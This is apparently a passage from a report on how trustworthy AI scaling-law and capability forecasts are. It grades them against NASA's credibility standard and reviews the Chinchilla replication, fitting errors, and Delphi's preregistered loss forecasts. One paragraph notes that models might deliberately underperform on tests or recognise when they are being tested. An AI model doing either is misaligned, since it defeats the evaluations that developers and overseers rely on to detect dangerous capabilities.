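A mistake mostly costs money, and it can cost a lot. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion training tokens would have matched the predicted loss of Gopher, the oversized model from the first section, with about 30% of its compute, so the poor choice of settings wasted roughly 70% of the run's compute. NASA gives a cost overrun above 15% of a programme's budget as an example of level V. But a company's programme is usually much larger than one run, and a badly proportioned model still works. Level III seems fair for a large developer, which puts the decision in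 yellow. A start-up that has staked most of its money on one run should choose IV or V, which would put the decision in red.

#### Deciding how often to test for dangerous capabilities

The question of interest is how long a developer can wait between rounds of testing and still detect a precursor to a dangerous ability before the ability itself appears. The developer uses a trend or benchmark forecast to set the interval, and the tests then show whether the model has the ability.

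Suppose, for illustration, that the precursor appears when a model can complete one-hour tasks and the danger when it can complete eight-hour tasks. The time horizon must double three times to get from one to the other. If it doubles every seven months, that takes 21 months, and a yearly test looks safe. But if it doubles every three and a half months, the gap is only 10.5 months and could fall entirely between two yearly tests.

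The influence is moderate, level 3, because the developer has some results from the current model and many from earlier ones. The consequence is V because a missed weapons capability could lead to deaths. The next round of tests might catch the error in time, which is a reason to lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating, as with the FDA's drug vials.

The developer could move this decision from red to yellow by testing on a fixed schedule and using forecasts only to bring tests forward. The decision would then be based mostly on regular test results from the real model, which would reduce the forecast's influence to level 2. A forecast of slow progress could no longer do much harm, because it could not delay a test.

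#### Arguing before training that a model will stay below a threshold

The question of interest here is whether a planned model could have a specified dangerous ability when its training ends. The developer uses the forecast to argue that it could not, and starts the run without the precautions a more capable model would need.

Safety frameworks already allow developers to argue that an AI system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, and accepts that early versions of this argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Testers can check those limitations in a finished model, but before training, developers can only forecast them.

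The consequence is V. The influence is 4 if earlier models count as similar systems and 5 if they do not, and people could reasonably disagree about which applies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", in which case earlier models would be poor guides. Both combinations fall in red cells, so the developer would need to meet the full standard.

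### Why influence falls once a model exists

NASA sets the influence level by how much other information is available, so the level can change during a single project. Before training, it is 4 or 5. During the run, the developer can save copies of the partly trained model and test them, which lowers the level to about 3. These tests are incomplete because reinforcement learning is still to come. Once testers have examined the finished model, the level falls to 2, and extensive testing may lower it to 1. The level falls because less depends on the forecast, even though the forecast is no more accurate than before.

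This suggests an easy way to manage weak forecasts, which is to delay irreversible decisions until some test results are available. A developer could plan a run in stages, with tests between them, instead of relying on one safety argument made at the start. But a decision with catastrophic consequences is still yellow in NASA's matrix, even at the lowest level of influence.

The level falls only as far as people can trust the tests. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and that a model might deliberately underperform. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. If tests become less reliable, forecasts regain some of their influence. A credible forecast could also help to check the tests, since a model that scored far below its forecast would warrant a closer look. But testers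 would first have to know how often models that aren't deliberately underperforming miss the forecast by as much.

### The cost of forecasting too low or too high

If a forecast of a future model's capability is too low, the developer may test too late, leave the model poorly secured, or skip a safeguard that takes months to build. Some of these mistakes can't be undone. For example, nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model.

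A forecast that is too high can lead a developer to delay a harmless model, spend heavily on protections it does not need yet, and withhold useful products. It can also hurt safety. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument suits a company that would prefer not to pause, but the risk is real when no common rule binds its competitors. False alarms may also make people less willing to act on the next warning.

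An overly optimistic forecast for a training run can persuade a developer to pay for a model that disappoints. An overly pessimistic one can lead the developer to cancel a worthwhile run, or to miss a bug because the poor result it causes matches the forecast.

NASA's matrix has only one consequence level for each decision, so an assessor should rate underestimates and overestimates separately. For the safety argument before training, an underestimate that misses a danger is level V, while an overestimate that causes an unnecessary delay might be level III. A developer making that argument needs to know how likely the model is to exceed the threshold, which a single best estimate of its capability does not provide.

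Let p be the probability that the model exceeds the threshold, M the loss from missing the danger, and F the loss from a false alarm. If the only options are going ahead and delaying, delaying is better when pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F/(F + M). If the loss from a missed danger would be 99 times the loss from a false alarm, the developer should delay whenever p is above 1%.

Suppose a developer forecasts a score of 60 on a test where 70 is the danger threshold. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of reaching 70 is about 2.3%, and the developer should delay. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the chance is about 0.6%, and the developer should go ahead. A one-point difference in the estimated standard deviation therefore reverses the decision.

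## Re-analyses that check the fits, the data and the review

When one point of standard deviation can reverse a decision, even small fitting errors matter. The best-known scaling law had fitting errors, and outsiders had to rebuild the data and repeat the calculation to find them.

NASA's standard divides verification into two parts. Code verification checks that a program does what its author intended. Solution verification looks for numerical errors in a particular result, for example because the program stopped searching before it reached the best answer. Both apply to curve fitting as well as to simulations.

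### Checking a curve fit

To verify a fitting program, an analyst invents a law, calculates the losses that follow from it, and gives the program only those losses. The program should return the constants the analyst started with. The data contain no noise, so a wrong answer means the program or the method is at fault.

Under the law L = 1.5 + 4/x^0.5, where x is the model's size in units of 10 million parameters, models of size 1, 4, 16 and 64 have losses of 5.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0. The loss falls by 2, then 1, then 0.5. Each fourfold increase in size halves the drop, so the exponent must be 0.5. If the drops keep halving, the remaining ones add up to another 0.5, which puts the floor at 1.5. The smallest model's loss is 4 above that floor, so the last constant is 4. A working fitting program has to recover these three constants from the four sizes and losses.

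Solution verification checks whether the fitting program stopped too early. The program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. If the analyst sets that threshold too loosely, the program might stop at 1.6, 3.9 and 0.53. Those constants reproduce all four losses to within about 0.03, and the curve would look fine on a graph. But for a model 64 times larger than the largest of the four, they give a loss of 1.65 where the true law gives 1.56, an error nearly three times as large. The analyst can catch this by changing the constants slightly. Raising 3.9 to 3.91 reduces the total squared error, which shows that the search had not finished.

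Noise in real training runs makes an unfinished search harder to notice, because the analyst doesn't know how small the remaining error should be. Neither check would reveal bad measurements in the data.

### The replication of the Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and amount of training text in three ways. The third was to fit the five-constant formula from the first section. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You of Epoch AI tried to repeat that fit.

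They had to work from a figure in the original paper that showed each training run as a coloured dot. They converted the figure to a file format that stores the position and colour of every dot as text, then took each model's size and compute from the dot's position and its loss from the colour. The colour scale had only 256 steps, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs and set aside five with unusually high losses, all trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Including those five did not change their main conclusions.

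| Constant | Original fit | Replication | Standard error of the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A (size of the parameter penalty) | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B (size of the data penalty) | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| a (exponent for parameters) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| b (exponent for data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The differences in E and b are far too large to be due to chance. The standard errors for A and B are so large that the data hardly determine either constant on its own.

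Rounding accounted for most of the poor fit. The paper printed b as 0.28, but the replication team found the more precise value, 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file. For a training set of 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data penalty about 13% too large. Even the precise constants, however, fitted significantly worse than the new ones.

The rest came from a search that stopped too early. The original program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The same constants minimise the average and the sum, but averaging makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program reached its stopping threshold before it had found the best constants. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

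The same fault had produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. The original team had estimated it by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data to see how much the constants vary. Every refit stopped soon after it started, so the constants barely moved and the estimate looked very precise. The replication's interval was about 50 times wider.

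The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts the team's other two methods and the ratio of 20 they used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20, so the practical advice that developers followed still holds.

The correction matters more for forecasts of loss. The corrected constants raise Gopher's predicted loss from 1.99 to 2.00 and Chinchilla's from 1.94 to 1.97, which cuts Chinchilla's predicted advantage by more than half, from 0.057 to 0.026. The difference between the published and corrected predictions also grows with scale. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the published constants give a loss of 1.80 and the corrected ones 1.88.

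### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models over more text because they found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5 and attributed the difference mostly to the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, but two re-analyses from 2024 found other causes.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) examines how each team counted parameters. A language model contains an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues included this table in N, while Kaplan and colleagues left it out. The table hardly affects the count for a model with 70 billion parameters, but it makes up about half of a model with 20 million, and many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were no larger than that. Because the table's share shrinks as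 models grow, a count that omits it rises proportionally faster than the true size, and the exponent comes out too high.

To test this explanation, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' law to calculate the exponent someone would find if they left out the embedding table and studied only models in Kaplan and colleagues' range. It was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They then trained five very small models. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Both exponents came from the same training runs, so this is convincing evidence that the way parameters are counted affects the exponent, at least at that scale.

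Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, studied the question with more than 900 training runs. They first imitated Kaplan and colleagues' procedure, then corrected it in stages. These results are from one of two datasets, and those from the other were similar.

| Procedure | Exponent | Growth in best model size with 100 times the compute |
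|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 53 times |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.699 | 25 times |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 16 times |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 14 times |
| Tune the settings for each model size, without any decay | 0.518 | 11 times |

The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues set it to about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, more text than some of the small models should have seen in their whole training. Those models needed extra text to get past the warm-up. The last row has no learning-rate decay and still agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues, so decay cannot be the main cause of the disagreement.

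The two explanations overlap, but Pearce and Song can account for the gap with parameter counting and small models alone, whereas Porian and colleagues also needed the warm-up and the tuning. This is partly because they started from different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they reduced to 0.73 by correcting for batch size (the amount of text processed in each training step). Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues' first row corresponds to the raw one.

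Code verification would not have caught these problems. Kaplan and colleagues' program could have perfectly recovered the constants of any invented law used to test it, but its inputs came partly from badly trained small models and used a definition of model size that gave a misleading trend. NASA's standard covers such problems under data pedigree.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that readers could interpret the model sizes in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2%, but that the choice hardly changed the main results. When they deliberately distorted the sizes, additive and systematic errors changed the results most. Leaving out the embedding table is roughly that kind of error, because it removes a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's.

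### Newer checks of the fitting methods

Many developers use Hoffmann and colleagues' second method instead of the five-constant formula. They choose several compute budgets and train models of different sizes at each one. For each budget, they plot loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point as the best size. A line through those lowest points gives the best size for a larger budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the method's users.

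They gave this method perfect artificial data from the Chinchilla law, and it failed to recover the law. A parabola is symmetrical, but the true curve is lopsided unless the exponents for parameters and data are equal, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is slightly to one side of the true minimum. This shift multiplies every estimate of the best size by the same factor, which leaves the exponent correct but the overall level wrong. When they extended the result to 10^24 operations, the recommended number of tokens was 0.3% too low if the tested sizes ranged from half to double the optimum, and 5.1% too low if they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. With a much more lopsided law, the error reached 23%. These errors did not come from a bug, and nobody would have noticed them in a real dataset, where the right answer is unknown.

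For an ordinary text model, a bias of a few per cent is tolerable. The bias can be larger in real experiments because developers have to guess the best model size and may test too many models on one side of it. Czech and colleagues took the data for Meta's Llama 3 from a published figure and found that the parabola method's estimate of the best amount of training text was about 60% higher than the estimate from a direct fit of the formula. They calculated that using the higher estimate would waste 6.5% of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model, or about $1.4 million. Once they removed the compute budgets with badly centred or nearly flat curves, the two estimates were nearly the same. The 6.5% is a forecast, since it assumes that the directly fitted formula is right at a scale where nobody trained the alternative model.

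They recommend a simpler way to fit the formula directly. For any pair of exponents, a program can calculate the best values of E, A and B exactly, so it has to search over only the two exponents instead of all five constants. On noise-free data, this method recovered every constant to about one part in a billion.

Even a good search does not prove that it has found the best answer. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) provides that proof with a method called branch and bound. The program divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the fitting error within each box. It discards any box whose limit is higher than the error of the best set found so far, splits the others into smaller boxes, and repeats. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best set by more than a chosen amount.

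They used this to check the standard search on four published sets of training runs, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3. With 3,125 starting points, the standard search ended with a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum. On the Llama 3 data, a search from 32 starting points did better than one from 3,125. Hoffmann and colleagues were right to try many starting points, but a search that does so can still miss the minimum.

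Many different sets of constants also fit the data about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for sets that matched the runs at least as closely as the standard fit, then extrapolated them to 300 times the largest run's compute. The most extreme sets gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. A better search narrows this range but may not eliminate it. On artificial data they designed to be ambiguous, the estimates from two sets with fitting errors less than 0.12% apart still differed by a factor of about 75. A forecast can therefore remain very uncertain even when solution verification fully succeeds.

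Some choices of training runs determine the constants better than others. If model size and the amount of training text always increase together, the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), one choice of runs for models trained on Wikipedia gave 4.26 million for the constant A, and another gave 239.

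The formula itself may also be too rigid. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports a test on the 245 runs recovered from the Chinchilla figure. On runs kept out of the fit, two flexible machine-learning methods had just over half the formula's squared error. This is a good reason to doubt that the formula is the best description of the data, but a weaker reason to forecast with the flexible methods, because those runs lay within the range of the data and the methods give no indication of how the curve should continue beyond it.

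### What outsiders can and cannot check

Most of this work would have been unnecessary if the original teams had published their data. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that such gaps are normal. Forty-five of the papers gave a numerical law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Nineteen released their analysis code, and 17 released scores or trained models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, though that choice explains much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla. Most reported no meaningful test of the law.

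Li and colleagues also refitted three datasets, changing one decision at a time. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio under the fitted law was below 18 for large budgets. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22, so the choice of runs had largely determined the answer. In another test, they started the search from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and got nearly the same constants back, although a wider search found a better fit. Someone replicating the law this way could easily have thought the constants were confirmed when the search had only stopped close to where it started.

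Checking is much easier when a team releases everything, as the open project Marin did for Delphi, a family of language models it trained to study scaling. Marin used the smaller models to predict the loss of the largest, registered the prediction in advance, and came within 0.2%. It has released the trained models, the training recipe, the data behind every figure with a link to each run's log, and the programs that rebuild the training text from public sources. Mlodozeniec and Frei could therefore refit Delphi's scaling law from the training runs, whereas for Chinchilla and Llama 3 they relied on points that others had read off figures.

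OpenAI's recent chart of pretraining loss is near the other extreme, because it leaves out the compute and training data behind each model.

| Question for an outside checker | Delphi | OpenAI's loss chart |
|---|---|---|
| Are the reported losses correct? | Download the models and measure them again | Take the company's word |
| Did the team fit the scaling formula properly? | Refit it to the released runs | No way to tell without model sizes and token counts |
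| Did the team train the small models well? | Read the recipe and the logs | No way to tell |
| Is a trend line through the dates correct? | Not applicable, since Delphi forecasts from compute | Recalculate it from the published points |

OpenAI still deserves some credit, because METR's analysts could measure the recent acceleration only after the company published these figures. But a limit on pretraining loss would need much more than a chart, because a company is reporting on its own compliance if nobody outside it can remeasure its models' losses.

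### Review and record-keeping

NASA grades the review of a model separately from the model. An informal review by colleagues earns level 1, and a formal internal review earns level 2. Level 3 requires independent reviewers who consider every other factor in the assessment. At level 4, reviewers must also grade the evidence themselves and reproduce the results. The review must be favourable at every level, so a team gets no credit for a review that finds serious faults until the team has fixed them.

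By that measure, the Chinchilla law has had a better review than most forecasts get. Besiroglu and colleagues had no part in the original work, reproduced the fit, and identified the cause of the error with help from one of the original researchers. But they did this two years after Hoffmann and colleagues had published the law and trained Chinchilla. NASA asks how recent a review was relative to the work, and a review of a forecast is most useful after the small runs and before the large one. A developer could then give a reviewer the small runs' losses, the fitting program and the predicted figure. The reviewer would not need access to the models, and repeating the fit would take very little compute compared with the large run.

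METR and other outside evaluators reached access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. It is unclear whether any of these agreements lets an evaluator see the runs behind a capability forecast or repeat the calculation. Testing a finished model shows whether the forecast came true but not whether the developer had good grounds for it, so access to the model alone wouldn't be enough for level 4.

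NASA also grades how well a team manages its procedures and records, including configuration management, which means keeping track of which version of something is current. The Chinchilla paper printed a less precise value of the exponent b than its source file contained, and everybody who used the printed value got a worse forecast. Trend forecasts have the same weakness. A forecast based on METR's time horizon means little unless the forecaster records which models, which version of the test and which doubling time went into it.

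### Grades for the three test cases

NASA separates a model's development from its use. For a capability forecast, development covers the training runs or test scores and the curve fitted to them, and use covers a particular prediction made with that curve. Review and process management therefore get two grades each, one for development and one for use. A forecast reaches a level only if it meets all of that level's conditions. Level 0 means "insufficient evidence" and doesn't imply that the work is bad.

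The grades below are one reading of NASA's definitions and rest only on public evidence. Delphi represents the loss forecast, Delphi's predictions of test scores represent the benchmark forecast, and a line through METR's time horizons represents the trend forecast.

| Factor | Loss | Benchmark | Trend | Wording relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 2 | 1 | 1 | Level 2: "Uncertainties in all data are at least estimated". Level 1: "Sources of all significant data are known" |
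| Verification | 1 | 1 | 1 | Level 1: "Verification is informal, with some documentation" |
| Review of development | 0 | 0 | 0 | Level 1, not met: "Favorable informal internal peer review" |
| Review of use | 0 | 0 | 0 | Level 1, not met: the same words |
| Process management in development | 1 | 1 | 0 | Level 1: "Requirements for M&S products are informally documented" (M&S stands for models and simulations) |
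| Process management in use | 1 | 1 | 0 | Level 1: the same words |

Delphi earns level 2 for data pedigree because outsiders can trace its training runs to public logs. It narrowly meets the uncertainty condition. Marin repeated some of the larger runs with different random seeds, but the spread between those repeats gives only a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the single runs behind the fit. The benchmark forecast gets a lower grade because it also uses a pool of other developers' models, whose training Marin did not control, to turn predicted probabilities into test scores. For the trend forecast, the sources of the scores are known, but Costa's audit found that few systems have both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute.

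Verification is at level 1 throughout because level 2 requires documented checks of every component, with most important errors inside limits the project has set. Marin's model card sets no such limits for the fit. Verification should be the easiest of the six grades to raise, because the tests on artificial data and the branch-and-bound search already exist. A forecaster only has to apply them and state how much error is acceptable. Verifying a trend forecast is easier still, because a straight line has an exact solution and needs no search, though this doesn't make the trend more likely to continue.

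The zeros for review are the harshest grades here. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined Delphi's fit independently and found ambiguity that the standard method hides, but they did not set out to review the forecast. Marin's model card mentions no review. With its corrected constants, the Chinchilla law could reasonably earn level 1 or 2 for its development, because the re-analyses covered its data and fit, and Hoffmann and colleagues had tested its implications by training Chinchilla. Costa's audit covers the evidence behind trend forecasts, but its findings were far from favourable.

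Level 1 for process management is slightly generous to Delphi. The recipe, the code and the registered prediction informally record what the team did and which version it used, but NASA also expects defined roles, and the model card does not define them. A trend forecast gets 0 because its author usually takes the scores from someone else and does not control how the test changes. An analyst who published the exact data, the date and the rule for updating the line would have a good case for level 1.

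A loss forecast that a company releases only as a chart would get 0 on nearly every row. The company may keep excellent records, and its own staff could justify higher grades for internal decisions. But a regulator or competitor relying on the same forecast can't give it credit for evidence they can't see.

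## Training experiments that test forecasts of loss

After checking a forecast's data and calculation, an assessor turns to validation. NASA starts with the conceptual model, the assumptions behind the calculation. For a loss forecast, the main assumption is that the penalties for limited size and limited data follow power laws. Each doubling of the model's size, for example, would then shrink the size penalty by the same fraction. Without some reason to expect power laws, a forecaster can rely only on the past pattern.

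### Why loss might follow a power law

Most explanations start from regularities in the data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out one for linear regression, where a model predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of its inputs. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The inputs vary in many independent directions, some much more than others. The variances along these directions, listed from largest to smallest, are the data's spectrum.
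2. In natural images and text, the spectrum falls as a power law. The k-th variance is roughly proportional to 1/k^s, where s is greater than 1.
3. A model with N parameters can represent about N directions. The variance it misses adds up to roughly 1/N^(s−1).
4. Training picks up the strong directions first, so D examples leave the weaker ones unlearned. This adds an error that shrinks as a power of D.
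5. Some noise remains that no model can predict.

The total has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. If s is 1.5, multiplying the number of parameters by 100 cuts the size penalty to a tenth. IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, describes a related model in which it is best to increase parameters and data in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found in practice.

Another derivation starts from Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) proves that Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, under which the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length. It then proves that Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's law, under which the information one stretch of text carries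 about the next also grows as a power of length, and that the scaling of loss follows from Hilberg's law. If this is right, the power law for loss comes largely from language and does not depend on a particular architecture or training method.

These arguments explain the shape of the curve, but a forecaster also needs the exponents. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, say that no earlier theory could predict them for a modern language model trained on real text. Their theory uses two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows longer. With more data, a model can detect fainter and more distant correlations, so it can use a longer context. The team used these two rates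 to calculate how fast loss should fall with more data, without adjusting any constant to fit the training runs. The predicted rates closely matched those of models they trained on a collection of simple stories and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

This is the strongest theoretical support so far, because the prediction could have failed. But it covers only training limited by data, and the two modest datasets are very different from the mixtures that companies use.

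Researchers also disagree about where the power law comes from. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) defends the newer view that it arises from general features of neural networks, even when the data contain no power law. On this view, changing the data or architecture changes the size of the penalties but not the exponents, and the exponent for parameters should be about one third for well-proportioned models. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of about 0.35 is consistent with that, but one match is weak evidence.

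The dispute affects what a developer must measure after changing the mix of training text. Under the newer view, the developer could keep the old exponents and fit only the sizes of the penalties. If the exponents come from the data, the developer has to measure them again.

Another weakness of the older derivations, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out, is that they apply to linear regression and closely related methods, and it is unclear how well these represent language models. A language model learns its own way of representing text as it trains. According to *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), the spectrum that matters for such networks is the one after training, and the spectrum at the start can't predict how they scale. This is a problem for forecasters, who need to know before training how a model will scale.

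Theory therefore reasonably supports the shape of the curve, but developers still have to measure most of the constants. None of these derivations gives the scale at which the curve will stop fitting.

### Predictions made before the large run

The best-known early test was OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). The team fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of its results. They measured loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate, but gave neither the size of the error nor enough detail for outsiders to repeat the fit.

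Academic groups have since published more detailed tests. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and predicted the loss of two large runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One of those runs trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. A scaling law can therefore also work for small models trained on a large amount of text.

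Similar forecasts have worked outside language modeling. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to particle-collision models trained with up to 3 × 10^18 operations. They then trained five more models with up to about 100 times as much compute. The forecasts of loss were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

### The Delphi forecast

Delphi, the open family of models from the last section, provides the most useful test because outsiders can check so much of it. Marin designed a recipe that determines all the training settings from a compute budget.

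The recipe addresses several problems that had misled Kaplan and colleagues. Each run raises its learning rate over the first 10% of training and lowers it over the last 20%, so the schedule always matches the run's length. Longer runs also use a lower learning rate, which the recipe sets by multiplying a reference value by (2.5 billion / D)^0.3, where D is the number of training tokens. A run of 628 billion tokens therefore uses about 19% of the reference value. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, keeps the overall size of each block of parameters fixed. This removes weight decay, a setting that Marin would otherwise have had to choose again at each scale.

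The small runs each used between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 operations. At each budget, Marin trained models of different sizes to find the best one, so some were deliberately the wrong size for their budget. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* documents a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) count 81 of these small runs and describe a separate sweep of 3,737 runs over seven optimiser settings, which gives some idea of how much experimenting can go into a predictable recipe.

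Marin registered a forecast of the loss for a training run of 10^23 operations, 333 times the largest budget in the fit. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss. The model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens.

Marin trained three models at each of 10^21 and 10^22 operations, using different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and other chance features of a run. It trained only one at 10^23, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, their own study of how well Delphi's test scores can be forecast. The loss from a second run could have been closer to the prediction or further from it.

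### What an error of 0.2% means

Stating a forecast's error as a percentage of total loss makes almost any forecast look good, because most of the loss remains at every scale. It is better to compare the error with the predicted drop in loss from the extra compute. A forecast of no improvement would have an error of 100% on this measure.

The corrected Chinchilla constants give a rough estimate of the drop in loss for models of Delphi's size, from about 2.42 for a well-proportioned run of 3 × 10^20 operations to 2.03 for Delphi's largest run, or 0.39. An error of 0.2% is about 0.004, or 1% of that drop. Delphi used different text, so its true drop will differ somewhat, but it would have to be several times smaller for the forecast to look poor.

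Li and Liu also scored the Delphi team's forecast on all seven larger runs, using the average loss over Paloma, a varied collection of texts. The forecast's average error was 0.0182. Their baseline, a plain fit of the Chinchilla formula to the same small runs, had an average error of 0.149. The table compares these errors with the losses and drops in loss that the corrected Chinchilla constants predict.

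| Forecast | Error | Share of total loss | Share of predicted drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi team, largest run | 0.004 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Delphi team, average of seven runs | 0.018 | 0.8% | 8% |
| Plain Chinchilla fit, average of seven runs | 0.149 | 7% | 66% |

The well-known 0.2% error is thus much smaller than the team's average, even though it comes from the longest extrapolation. Part of the gap may come from a difference in the texts used to measure loss, but luck probably helped too. An error of 0.018 is small enough for planning a budget, but less adequate for choosing between designs with losses as close as those of Gopher and Chinchilla, unless it affects both equally.

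The last row is more worrying, because its 7% error amounts to about two thirds of the expected improvement. The runs were the same and only the method of prediction differed, so Delphi's success doesn't show that anyone who fits the standard formula to good data will get a good forecast. This is less surprising given Mlodozeniec and Frei's finding that equally close fits to Delphi's runs diverge at larger scales.

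Li and Liu's own method used a neural network that predicts results from tables of past results. Its average error on the seven runs was 0.0093, about half the team's, but its error on the largest run was 0.032. Li and Liu made these predictions after the results were public, so the comparison is less strict than Marin's test.

### Later forecasts with different recipes

Marin has since forecast the loss of mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) covers a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. The finished model's loss was lower than the 2.252 the team had registered, which is a good result for the model but still a forecasting error.

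A harder test began in August 2026 with a model of 535 billion parameters. Marin's official law used only four smaller runs and fixed the floor at 1.5 in advance. Li and Liu saved that law and a forecast of their own, then compared both with the next 14 measurements from the live run. The official law was off by 0.0576 on average, or about 2.6% of the loss at that stage. Li and Liu's forecast was off by 0.0216, but it had also used the first five measurements from the large run. Without those measurements, its error was 0.0788, which was worse than the official law's.

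These were forecasts of the loss partway through training, which is a different test from forecasting the final loss. On 24 September the run's public log marked it as crashed, with 14.6% of the planned training done, so neither forecast of the final loss had been tested by then. Still, the early results suggest that Delphi's accuracy depended on having many small runs of the same kind.

Measurements from early in a large training run can help a great deal in forecasting its final loss. *Universal scaling law* (2026) applies a new formula to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The fit used smaller models and the first three of the large model's 95 saved checkpoints, all from before training was 23% complete. It predicted the large model's final loss to within 0.3%, at about 130 times the compute of the smaller models.

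Microsoft's own fitted law for these models is L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^−0.177, where L is loss and C is compute in operations. Under this law, a 130-fold increase in compute from 10^22 operations lowers loss from 1.124 to 0.877. An error of 0.3% would be about 1% of that drop, a similar share to that for Delphi's largest run. But a developer can only make this forecast after paying for the first part of training, so it could justify stopping a disappointing run early but not starting it.

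### Where the formula breaks

The successful tests covered only conditions that suit the formula. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, identify three situations that the formula can't describe with any choice of constants.

The first is very little data, where the predicted loss rises without limit as the number of training tokens approaches zero. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, 1,000 tokens give a data penalty of about 167. A model that has learned nothing and gives the same probability to each of 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of only 10.4.

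The formula also fails for models that are too large for their dataset. Such models can memorise a small dataset and then do worse on new examples, but in the formula a larger model always has a lower loss, even if the amount of data stays the same. When Bryant and Liu trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images, the loss was lowest at about 250,000 parameters and rose for larger networks.

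The formula also cannot represent repeated data. It uses only D, the amount of training data, so it predicts the same loss for ten passes through a billion tokens as for one pass through ten billion. Developers increasingly need to know the difference as they run short of new text.

Bryant and Liu propose a longer formula:

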